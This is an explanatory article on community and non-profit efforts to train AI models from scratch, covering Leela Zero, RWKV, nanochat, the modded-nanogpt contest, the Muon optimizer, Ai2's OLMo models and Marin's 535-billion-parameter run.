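Three programmers led projects that trained networks from scratch, whereas students who fine-tune LLaMA or Qwen rely on a company to pay for pretraining. The three programmers got their computing power in different ways. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian engineer at the browser developer Mozilla, asked people to help train a Go program on their home computers. Bo Peng, a member of EleutherAI known online as BlinkDL, trained an unusual kind of language model on donated GPUs. Andrej Karpathy, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran an education start-up, Eureka Labs, used a single machine that anyone could rent by the hour.

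### Leela Zero and the 1,700-year estimate

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and become stronger than any human. DeepMind kept the weights private. Pascutto, who had already written a Go program called Leela, rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's network from the paper to see how fast it would run on a gaming graphics card.

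The results were discouraging, as Pascutto explained in *Zero performance* (2017), a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers. AlphaGo Zero evaluated 1,600 positions before each move. DeepMind's hardware did this in 0.4 seconds, but Pascutto's card needed 9.3. DeepMind had used 29 million games, and Pascutto assumed 200 moves in each:

29 million games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,700 years

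Pascutto asked the list to find a mistake in the calculation, ideally one of a factor of 100. Another member replied that DeepMind had reportedly used thousands of TPUs, which would explain the number. Pascutto hoped to share the work among volunteers but expected about ten to join, or 80 with great luck, so the job would still take 20 to 170 years.

The group therefore decided to start small. Álvaro Begué suggested a network with half as many layers and half as many filters in each, which would need about an eighth of the computation. Pascutto thought that evaluating 400 positions per move instead of 1,600 would also be enough. Together, these changes would cut the computation by a factor of about 32. The smaller network would be weaker. DeepMind had reported a gap of almost 900 rating points between its 20-block and 40-block networks (a block is a group of layers), and at that gap the stronger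 player wins about 99% of games. But the volunteers could save their games and use them later to train a bigger network.

#### Self-play, training and the match

Pascutto released the program, Leela Zero, on 25 October 2017. Volunteers installed a small program that ran in the background, downloaded the current best network and had it play games against itself.

The network estimates how promising each move is in a given position and who will win. The program uses these estimates to search through likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. At the end of a game, the volunteer's computer sent the server a record of every position. According to Leela Zero's documentation, each record held the last eight board positions, the winner, and 362 numbers showing how much of the search went to each possible move (one for each of the board's 361 points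 and one for passing).

The server then trained a new network to predict the winner and the results of the search. The new network could then predict, without searching, some of the good moves that the program had previously found only by searching. Searching with the new network produced even better moves, which became the next training examples.

Training sometimes makes a network worse, so volunteers' computers tested each new network in a match of up to 400 games against the current best. The new network replaced the current best if it won at least 55% of the games. The match could stop early if the result was clear.

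This work was easy to divide among volunteers because most of it consisted of separate games. Pascutto had estimated that one gaming graphics card could train a new full-size network in 4.5 hours but would take 8.5 days to play the 400 test games. A volunteer needed only a copy of the network and sent back a small file, so a slow connection mattered little. If someone switched off their computer, the project lost only one unfinished game.

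#### How strong it became

More than 500 computers were usually connected, several times Pascutto's most optimistic guess, and they contributed millions of games. The first network, in November 2017, had a single layer with eight filters. The last had 47 million weights and 40 blocks, as many blocks as the larger version of AlphaGo Zero. In April 2018, Leela Zero came third in an international tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou, behind two programs from the Chinese company Tencent. Its later networks were stronger than human professionals, and anyone could download them.

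Companies could still make progress much faster than volunteers. Days after the tournament, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, another copy of DeepMind's system, trained on about 2,000 GPUs. ELF had beaten Leela Zero in 980 of about 1,000 games. Because Facebook published the weights, Leela Zero's volunteers could use ELF to generate some of their own training games.

Pascutto started the project and wrote the original program, but the method was DeepMind's, and volunteers supplied most of the computing power and some of the code. In early 2018 Gary Linscott and others adapted the code for chess as Leela Chess Zero. Pascutto closed the Go server in February 2021 and directed volunteers to newer projects, including KataGo. David Wu first trained KataGo on hardware belonging to his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, and later on volunteers' computers. KataGo's latest version came out in August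 2026.

### Why language models are harder to pool

In Leela Zero, only the server changed the weights. In ordinary pretraining, all the computers have to exchange corrections after every step. The 1-billion-parameter model in the first section would need about 40,000 steps if each step used 500,000 tokens. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is 2 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to upload over a fast home connection:

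40,000 steps × 16 seconds ≈ 178 hours

That is more than twice the 83 hours a single H100 would need to train the whole model, so adding home computers would slow the work down.

In 2023 DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a way to exchange updates far less often. Each computer trains its own copy of the model on its own text for several hundred steps, then sends the total change in its weights. The program averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version back. With one exchange every 500 steps, the uploads in the example fall from 178 hours to about 21 minutes. Averaging could lose some of what the copies have learned, because they drift apart between exchanges. But in DeepMind's tests with eight copies of a small model, the final model was as good as one trained with an exchange at every step.

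DiLoCo solves the communication problem, but each participant still needs enough memory to train the whole model. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes. The larger projects have therefore connected data-centre servers in different places instead of gaming computers. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents.

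Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was the largest such run at the time, training 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Prelude used on an Italian supercomputer. Anyone with suitable servers could join and earn cryptocurrency. Because strangers might send useless or harmful updates, the organizers' software scored each contribution before accepting it, much as Leela Zero tested each new network in a match.

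### RWKV: a language model with a fixed-size memory

Peng began developing RWKV in 2020 to avoid a transformer's growing need for memory and computation as a text gets longer. For every token, each attention layer in a transformer stores a key, which is used to judge the token's relevance to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it can contribute to them. To produce the next token, each layer compares the latest token with all the stored keys, so the stored data and the number of comparisons both grow with the text.

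RWKV is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers, called the state, as it goes. In the first published version, each layer keeps two running totals:

a = decay × (previous a) + eᵏ × v

b = decay × (previous b) + eᵏ

Here v is the new token's value and k sets how much weight it gets. Dividing a by b gives a weighted average of the values of all the tokens the layer has processed. (The full formula weights the current token separately.) The decay is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each part of the state. With a decay of 0.9, a token's influence falls to about 35% after ten more tokens. A decay closer to 1 makes it last much longer.

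The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, in 40 layers that each process lists of 5,120 numbers. According to Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, the state holds five such lists per layer:

5 × 40 × 5,120 ≈ 1 million numbers, or 2 megabytes at 2 bytes each

A standard transformer of the same shape stores a key and a value in each layer for every token, which takes about 0.8 megabytes per token across all layers. It needs more memory than RWKV after three tokens, and about 6.6 gigabytes after 8,000. Many newer transformers reduce this by sharing keys and values, but their memory use still grows with the length of the text.

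Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to finish one token before starting the next. In RWKV, most of the calculation for a token doesn't depend on the state, so a GPU can do it for many tokens at once. It has to calculate only the running totals in order, which takes little work.

#### Donated chips and 34 co-authors

Stability AI, which had also sponsored Stable Diffusion, donated the computing power for the models in the 2023 paper. Peng trained six of them, from 169 million to 14 billion parameters, on one pass through the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. The largest took about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-J. Others, including the company Featherless AI and members of the role-play model group PygmalionAI, have since given GPU time for smaller experiments. RWKV's documentation acknowledges their help, especially with failed runs that were never made public.

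Peng devised the design, wrote the original code and trained every model, an unusual amount of work for one person. But the 2023 paper has 34 other authors. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI led the testing, Johan Wind of the University of Oslo helped speed up the GPU code, and others wrote most of the text and ran experiments on long documents and chat. EleutherAI's *Training LLMs* also lists RWKV among the collective's models. In September 2023 the project joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, and Peng's 2025 paper lists both EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation as affiliations.

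#### Results and weak points

Averaged over twelve language tests, RWKV performed about as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of compute, such as Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. Peng and colleagues left out LLaMA, which Meta had trained on far more text for its size, to compare designs rather than amounts of training. They also trained 45 more models of different sizes and found that RWKV improved with compute in the same regular way as transformers. Earlier researchers had doubted that recurrent networks could do this.

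A transformer can use any earlier word directly, whereas RWKV's fixed memory keeps only some of the earlier information, selected before the model processes what comes next. Peng and colleagues warned that RWKV might lose small details in very long texts. It was also sensitive to the order of a prompt. On one task, rearranging the prompt raised its score from 44.2% to 74.8%, probably because the model keeps more of the relevant details when the question comes first.

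Later versions used a larger state and better ways to update it. In RWKV-7, each layer's state consists of tables of 64 × 64 numbers, which the model reads and writes using keys. The first version could only let old information fade and add new information on top, so the two became mixed. RWKV-7 builds on the delta rule, which can replace a particular entry:

new table = old table + a × (new value − stored value) × key

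If *a* is 1, the new value replaces the one stored under that key, and if *a* is 0.5, the stored value moves halfway towards the new one. RWKV-7 can set *a* separately for each part of the key, and it can erase under one key while writing under another.

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this makes the design better at certain problems. For example, a single RWKV-7 layer can keep track of five objects through any number of swaps. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length. The proof shows that the design can represent a solution, but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn one from ordinary text.

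The largest RWKV-7 model in the 2025 paper had 2.9 billion parameters. It scored higher on multilingual tests than any earlier model of about 3 billion parameters and matched the best of them in English, although it was trained on far fewer tokens (5.6 trillion) than the leading models. Peng saved computing power by starting training from the weights of earlier RWKV versions.

Peng was still releasing models in 2026. The 7.2-billion-parameter version from August 2026 is a base model under a licence that allows any use. Its tables hold 8.4 million numbers, about eight times as many as the state of the 14-billion-parameter model from 2023. RWKV's release notes report no tests for safety or accuracy, and the project's documentation still lists sensitivity to prompts and poor recall as weaknesses. The largest RWKV model still has 14 billion parameters, as it did in 2023.

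Companies have used similar ideas on a larger scale, usually combined with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses a related delta-rule design in three-quarters of its layers and attention in the rest, so it saves much of the memory and can still retrieve exact words from earlier in the text.

### nanochat: GPT-2's score for $73

Karpathy released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that handles every stage of building a small chatbot, from pretraining to a web page for talking to it, in October 2025. He suggested renting a machine with eight H100s for about $24 an hour. Willison reported in *nanochat* that four hours of training produced a model that could just about hold a conversation, and that 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

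The measure of GPT-2's ability is CORE, a combined score on 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The full GPT-2 scores 0.2565. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy could beat that in 3.04 hours, for about $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000:

32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000

$43,000 ÷ $73 ≈ 600

This means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year over seven years. The record has since improved. The times below from 29 January to 5 February come from nanochat's leaderboard, and the March time comes from Blockchain News' *Karpathy's nanochat hits 2 hour GPT-2 training on 8x H100*.

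| Date | Training time on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 12 hours | $288 | First version |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | Many improvements, often from modded-nanogpt |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 hours | $70 | Larger model, trained for less time, with some 8-bit calculations |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | $66 | 1 million tokens per training step |
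| 5 March 2026 | about 2 hours | $48 | Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset and better use of 8-bit calculations |

#### Where the savings came from

A comparison with Grover suggests that cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in cost. Grover, a 2019 model the size of GPT-2, took 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and $25,000 to train. At the H100 speed assumed in the first section, Karpathy's $73 run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 110 times less computation, and each operation cost about a third as much. The split is rough, since Grover has no CORE score and may have trained for longer than it needed to. But nanochat's training cost also fell by a factor of six in five months on the same type of machine, which supports the same conclusion.

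Better training text is one reason nanochat needs less computation than GPT-2. OpenAI chose web pages for GPT-2 by their votes on Reddit, while newer datasets use trained classifiers to find clear, informative text. This also makes the comparison less even, since text rich in facts and explanations may help more with test questions than with tasks like writing a story. The 600-fold fall in cost is for reaching one score, and a nanochat model that matches GPT-2's score may still be worse at other things.

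The $73 also does not include the cost of earlier experiments. Many of the improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024 using Karpathy's earlier code.

### The modded-nanogpt contest

In May 2024 Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison described in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. Karpathy used eight A100s, and the same job took about 45 minutes on eight H100s. Jordan, an independent researcher who later joined OpenAI, turned it into a race to reach the same loss, 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27), on the same dataset as quickly as possible with eight H100s.

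Contestants cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then hardly moved until July, but fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. At $3 per GPU-hour, the record run cost less than a dollar. Since the chips and dataset stayed the same, the whole 19-fold speedup came from better code and changes to the model and its training.

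The records came from a combination of changes. Contestants added rotary embeddings, as GPT-J had, and limited most attention layers to nearby words. They used 8-bit numbers in part of the calculation, and started training with short attention spans and lengthened them as it went on. Each record came with its code, so others could check it and build on it. But a change that helps a very small model may not help a large one, and some records depend on details of the H100.

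The contest has also become a test for AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints. Prime Intellect later let agents try to set their own records, and published logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records from human contestants to keep improving.

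### Muon: from the contest to Kimi K2

The contest's most influential result was Muon, an optimizer that Jordan published in 2024 with six co-authors. An optimizer is the rule for how much to change each weight after a training step. Most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW. Both keep two running records for every weight, its recent corrections and their typical size, and scale each weight's correction separately.

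Muon treats the weights that connect two layers as one table. It keeps a running total of recent corrections, M, which is a table of the same shape. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength:

M = s₁ × pattern 1 + s₂ × pattern 2 + s₃ × pattern 3 + …

A few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly follows those and the model learns little from the others. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 before changing the weights. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, for example, the third pattern would then have about as much influence as the first.

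Finding the patterns exactly would take too long, but a short series of table multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, gives nearly the same result. Muon also needs only one running record per weight, which saves memory. Developers still use Adam for some parts of a model, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

Muon made the contest's training about 35% faster. PyTorch reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Muon reached the full GPT-2's performance about 25% faster than one trained with AdamW. A training run to that level costs $175, according to Muon's page on PyPI, a library of Python software.

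The contest made this result more convincing than those in a typical paper on a new optimizer. Researchers often compare their method with a poorly tuned Adam, which makes the new method look better than it is. In the contest, anyone who could get the same speed by tuning Adam would have taken the record.

It was still unclear whether Muon would work for large models. In February 2025 researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed that it could, with two changes. They shrank the weights slightly at each step to stop them from growing too large, and they adjusted the size of Muon's updates to match AdamW's, so developers could reuse their AdamW settings. In their experiments, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW for the same result. PyTorch now includes both Jordan's and Moonshot's versions.

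Moonshot then used a variant, MuonClip, to train Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters that it released with open weights in July 2025. At that scale, attention scores sometimes grew so large that they risked making training unstable. MuonClip shrinks the weights that produce those scores whenever the scores pass a limit.

Kimi K2's design happened to suit Muon. Muon needs a whole table at once, which is difficult when the table is split across many GPUs. *Dion3* (2026) explains that Kimi K2 consists mostly of many small sub-networks, so its tables stayed small despite the model's size, and Moonshot's way of dividing the model kept most of them whole. The software of the time also stored the training records in a convenient form that newer versions have dropped. Developers of other large models may have to do more engineering to get the same benefit.

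*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the models trained with Muon. It also reports that Muon tends to overshoot the best weights near the end of training unless developers reduce the learning rate carefully, because its updates stay the same size even when the corrections become small. The paper's experiments suggest starting with Muon and switching to AdamW later. Some of the experiments used nanochat's code and a small file of Shakespeare's writing, so the advice still needs testing on large models.

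## OLMo and Marin: fully open models on donated and granted compute

Between August and November 2026, the Marin project trained a 535-billion-parameter language model using a version of the Muon optimizer, and anyone could follow the run's charts online. Marin began at Stanford, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. The other main American developer of fully open language models is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle non-profit behind OLMo. Marin and Ai2 publish their whole training process and rely on others for much of their computing power. Ai2 has an award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia. Marin started on free Google TPUs and trained its largest model on compute donated by the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

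### Ai2 and the first OLMo models

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014. It had about 200 staff in early 2026, far more than a university research group, though some of its senior researchers were also professors at the University of Washington. Allen's company Vulcan funded it at first, then his estate, and then the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on his instructions.

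Ai2 released the first OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. To check that the code worked equally well on different chips, the team trained one version on up to 1,024 AMD GPUs at the public supercomputer LUMI and another on 216 Nvidia A100s from the company MosaicML. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the two versions scored almost the same after 2 trillion tokens. The released model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice as much as GPT-NeoX-20B.

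OLMo 2 followed with models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes them as competitive with Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size. It attributes their performance to a more stable design, better data late in training and newer post-training methods.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published the data and checkpoints for every stage of training:

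| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Training text | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, including web pages, code and scientific PDFs | 9.5 days on 512 H100s, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge | 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens, to extend the model's reach to about 65,000 tokens | 1 day |
| Post-training | Worked solutions, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable answers | 9 days |

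In midtraining, the team trained two copies of the model side by side, each on 512 GPUs, then merged their weights, much as hobbyists merge fine-tuned models. Post-training produced a reasoning version, Think, and a version that answers directly, Instruct.

A third version, RL-Zero, is meant for researchers. Ai2 made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using problems it had checked for overlap with the pretraining data. Outsiders can check RL-Zero's training data to help explain their results, which they could not do with Qwen when they saw random rewards improve its mathematics.

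Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for longer to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. *Olmo 3* compares it with other models after post-training:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | OLMo 2 32B | Apertus 70B | Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 39.0 | 90.2 |
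| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 88.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 36.4 | 26.0 | 31.3 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 57.5 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 45.0 | 67.3 |

Olmo scored close to Qwen 3 overall after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It was ahead in competition mathematics and far ahead at following precise instructions, but clearly behind on science questions. Ai2 ran these tests itself. A newer Qwen model of the same size, which also handles images, beat Olmo on most of them.

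The gap between Olmo 3.1 and the two older open models is mostly due to post-training. OLMo 2 and Apertus were not trained to reason at length before answering, which matters much more for mathematics than for general knowledge. Apertus took more than four times as many GPU-hours as Olmo 3.1, by the figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), so computing power does not explain Olmo 3.1's lead over it.

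In September 2026 Google engineers showed that Ai2 had published enough to repeat the work. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 7-billion-parameter model again from scratch, through pretraining and midtraining, on TPUs instead of GPUs and with different software. The copy matched the original on text that neither had trained on. The check was not fully independent, because Google wanted to show off its chips and software and Ai2's team is credited alongside the engineers. Still, no one outside Alibaba could reproduce Qwen to nearly this extent.

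### New chips and departing researchers

Ai2 won $152 million in 2025, with $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from NSF. The award runs for five years, and four universities help lead the project. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a major release was due about 18 months in. The first cluster of Nvidia B300 systems came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that open projects get more out of each GPU-hour because other groups can use the final model and learn from the experiments, which took up most of Olmo 3's computing time.

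Work under the award includes Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers, as Qwen3-Next does. Ai2 says Olmo Hybrid matched earlier models with as little as half the training data in some cases.

While the new hardware was arriving, Ai2 lost several leaders. Ali Farhadi, the chief executive, stepped down in March 2026 to work on larger models than Ai2 could afford. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to ask whether such work was the best use of donors' money. Later that month Farhadi joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's image and text models; and Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer.

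People who spoke to GeekWire said money was part of the reason. They said the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general yearly funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its strategy. All of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded, and the NSF and Nvidia award was unaffected.

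Nathan Lambert, who led post-training, has also left. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he says the institute fills a rare niche between academia and industry, and urges it to stay ambitious. Others have come back, including Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team who now leads its research.

Ai2's announcements in November 2026 are consistent with a move towards applications and smaller models, but don't prove it. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google gave the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for studying how abilities develop during training. Olmo 3 was still the newest fully open model on Lambert's October list.

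### Marin's open lab

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. In *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) call it an "open lab" because it publishes its experiments, settings and logs as well as the finished model. Someone who wants to try an idea describes it in a public post on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and submits the code for others to review. The experiment's charts appear online as soon as it starts running, and failed experiments stay on the record with the successful ones.

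Marin's first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google's TPU Research Cloud lent the team 512 TPU cores, and they started before settling on a recipe, planning to add better data and methods as they became available. They called this the "Tootsie Roll" process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of each day's batch into the next. Marin 8B equalled or beat Meta's model on 16 of 19 tests.

Marin 32B was harder to train. On most days one person kept the run going, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The run started on TPUs that Google could take back at any time, so the team had to adapt its settings to whatever chips were available. With three blocks of chips, for example, it used 7,680 sequences of text per training step because the number had to be divisible by three.

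The model's error also kept spiking before falling again. Outsiders could see the spikes in the public charts. According to Marin's retrospective, some told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The spikes got worse, and the team eventually changed the model's design partway through training, adding a step that keeps the numbers used in attention from growing too large. It also moved to a more reliable set of TPUs. The finished model was good, but Hall concluded that one full-time person on borrowed chips could not go much further.

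### Ten engineers and a series of rehearsals

Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, then offered to take Marin in. Hammerbacher, David Siegel and two others had founded Open Athena in 2024 to give academics access to the most advanced AI. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that ten people were working full-time on Marin a year after the move.

The larger team prepared for a big run by training several smaller models and predicting their results. Most were mixture-of-experts models. In a dense model like Olmo 3, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so even in a very large model, few parameters are active per token.

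| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 600 billion | about 10²³ |
| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | about 10²³ |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The team preferred this design for its efficiency. The recipe for the 129-billion-parameter model was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the one for Delphi, the team's series of dense models, but on real TPUs it was 3.6 times as efficient. Some of the efficiency gain is lost because the experts sit on different chips, which have to send tokens back and forth.

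Snowball was the first of these models to go through Marin's own post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base version beat Marin 32B on the tests used at the older model's launch, with a tenth of the compute. After post-training, the team judged Snowball to be 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of public data and good open software for reinforcement learning. Some start-ups buy private data instead, but doing so would defeat the purpose of an open lab.

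### Choosing 18 trillion tokens

Marin's pretraining data also came from other people's open releases. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of which came from a handful of developers.

The team first removed duplicates, which made up 2.13 trillion tokens. It then discarded any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's answers, so the model could not score well by memorizing them. A program sorted the rest into 40 topics and five quality levels, giving 200 groups.

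To decide how much to take from each group, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures. It used the results to fit a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, then used that formula to choose the proportions for the large run. A university lab could hardly afford this many trials, but Marin has published the results for others to use.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

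In September 2026 Open Athena announced the gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation and the run, which had begun a couple of weeks earlier. The gift supplied 768 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in data centres run by CoreWeave, which had also lent EleutherAI its GPUs. The donated GPUs arrived in mid-July, and the team wanted the best model it could finish by December.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains how this deadline shaped the design. Larry Dial, who led the work on the model and its training recipe, allotted about 25 days to preparation, 80 to training and 15 to a reserve. Each week the team asked whether starting immediately or spending another week speeding up the code would produce a better model. The team stayed close to designs it had already tested because a failed run would have been worse than a slightly less efficient one.

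Each of the model's 48 layers has 384 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token. Two more experts process every token. The usual rule, applied to the active parameters only, gives the training compute:

6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model of the same total size would have needed 23 times as much compute. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, gives a slightly higher estimate for the Marin model, 2.7 × 10²⁴, and assumes 18.75 trillion tokens.

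Eighty days on 768 GPUs is about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or $4.4 million at $3 an hour, though chips this new may well rent for more. Each GPU would have sustained about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, only a little more than the H100 in the first section's example. Olmo 3's final run used a similar number of GPU-hours but less than half the compute.

Dial was most worried about problems nobody had thought of. In the month before the launch, the team kept the GPUs busy with trial runs and looked through many charts by hand. They found two problems that could have ruined weeks of work later. In about one run in ten, a calculation split across several GPUs would occasionally go wrong and shrink the weights of the model's last layer. The charts looked fine at the original learning rate for the table that turns tokens into numbers, but when the team raised that rate by 20%, the largest jump in the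 table's corrections rose from about 6 times the typical size to about 60 times.

Pretraining finished on 5 November, 26 days ahead of schedule. According to Hall, the software recovered from hardware failures by itself, and nobody had needed to be on call.

### Forecasting the result

Before each large run, Marin publishes a prediction of the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity. This resembles preregistration in medicine, where researchers state what they expect before a trial so that they cannot adjust their claims afterwards. The prediction also helps the team notice problems early, since a loss that drifts above the predicted curve may mean something is wrong.

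The prediction comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of small models. A common form is:

loss = a + b ÷ computeᶜ

The team trains several models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute, finds the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses, and extends the curve to the size of the planned run. But settings such as the learning rate have to change with model size. If the team chooses them badly for the large model, that model will do worse than the curve predicts, no matter how well the curve fits the small ones.

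Marin first tested its method on Delphi. It predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2% from runs that used about 300 times less compute, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model's documentation. *Meta Models* (2026) later used the public Delphi results to compare forecasting methods on the seven largest runs. The Delphi team's forecasts had missed the actual loss by 0.018 on average, while a standard scaling law fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149. A newer statistical method had a lower average error, 0.009, but missed by 0.032 on the largest model.

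The team predicted that the 129-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 2.252, or a perplexity of about 9.5. Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the model did slightly better. Snowball's loss was also within 1% of its target.

A 1% error in predicted loss is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute, and lowering it by 0.2% takes about 4% more. Even so, for a group spending a one-off gift of compute, it is useful to know the result in advance to within the equivalent of a fifth of that compute.

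To predict how the 535-billion-parameter model would score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources, the team trained four smaller models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. Together, these used about 1% of the final run's compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the prediction as a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. It did make changes, including updating the data mixture.

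A score worse than predicted would therefore count against the method, but a better one could come from the improvements. Whether the forecast held depends on the Paloma score, not on the early finish. The evidence in the forecast's favour is indirect. The two previous mixture-of-experts runs landed within 1% of their targets, and Hall wrote in early September that this one was following its predictions. Even a good Paloma score would not show how useful the model is, because a model that predicts text well may still give poor answers after post-training.

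### How close to the frontier, and on whose terms

Open Athena says the run approaches the frontier in scale. This is fair for total parameters but less so for compute. The model has 535 billion parameters, more than half as many as Kimi K2, but the run used less than 40% as much compute as Apertus 70B and about a fifteenth as much as the largest Llama 3 model. Dial's own aim was to get nearer to the frontier and build a base for later work, without expecting to become most users' first choice.

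Few academics will be able to run the resulting model. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take 1,070 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires fourteen 80-gigabyte H100s. Many academics may find the smaller models and the public records more useful. The *Meta Models* study, for instance, needed only the settings and final losses of the Delphi runs.

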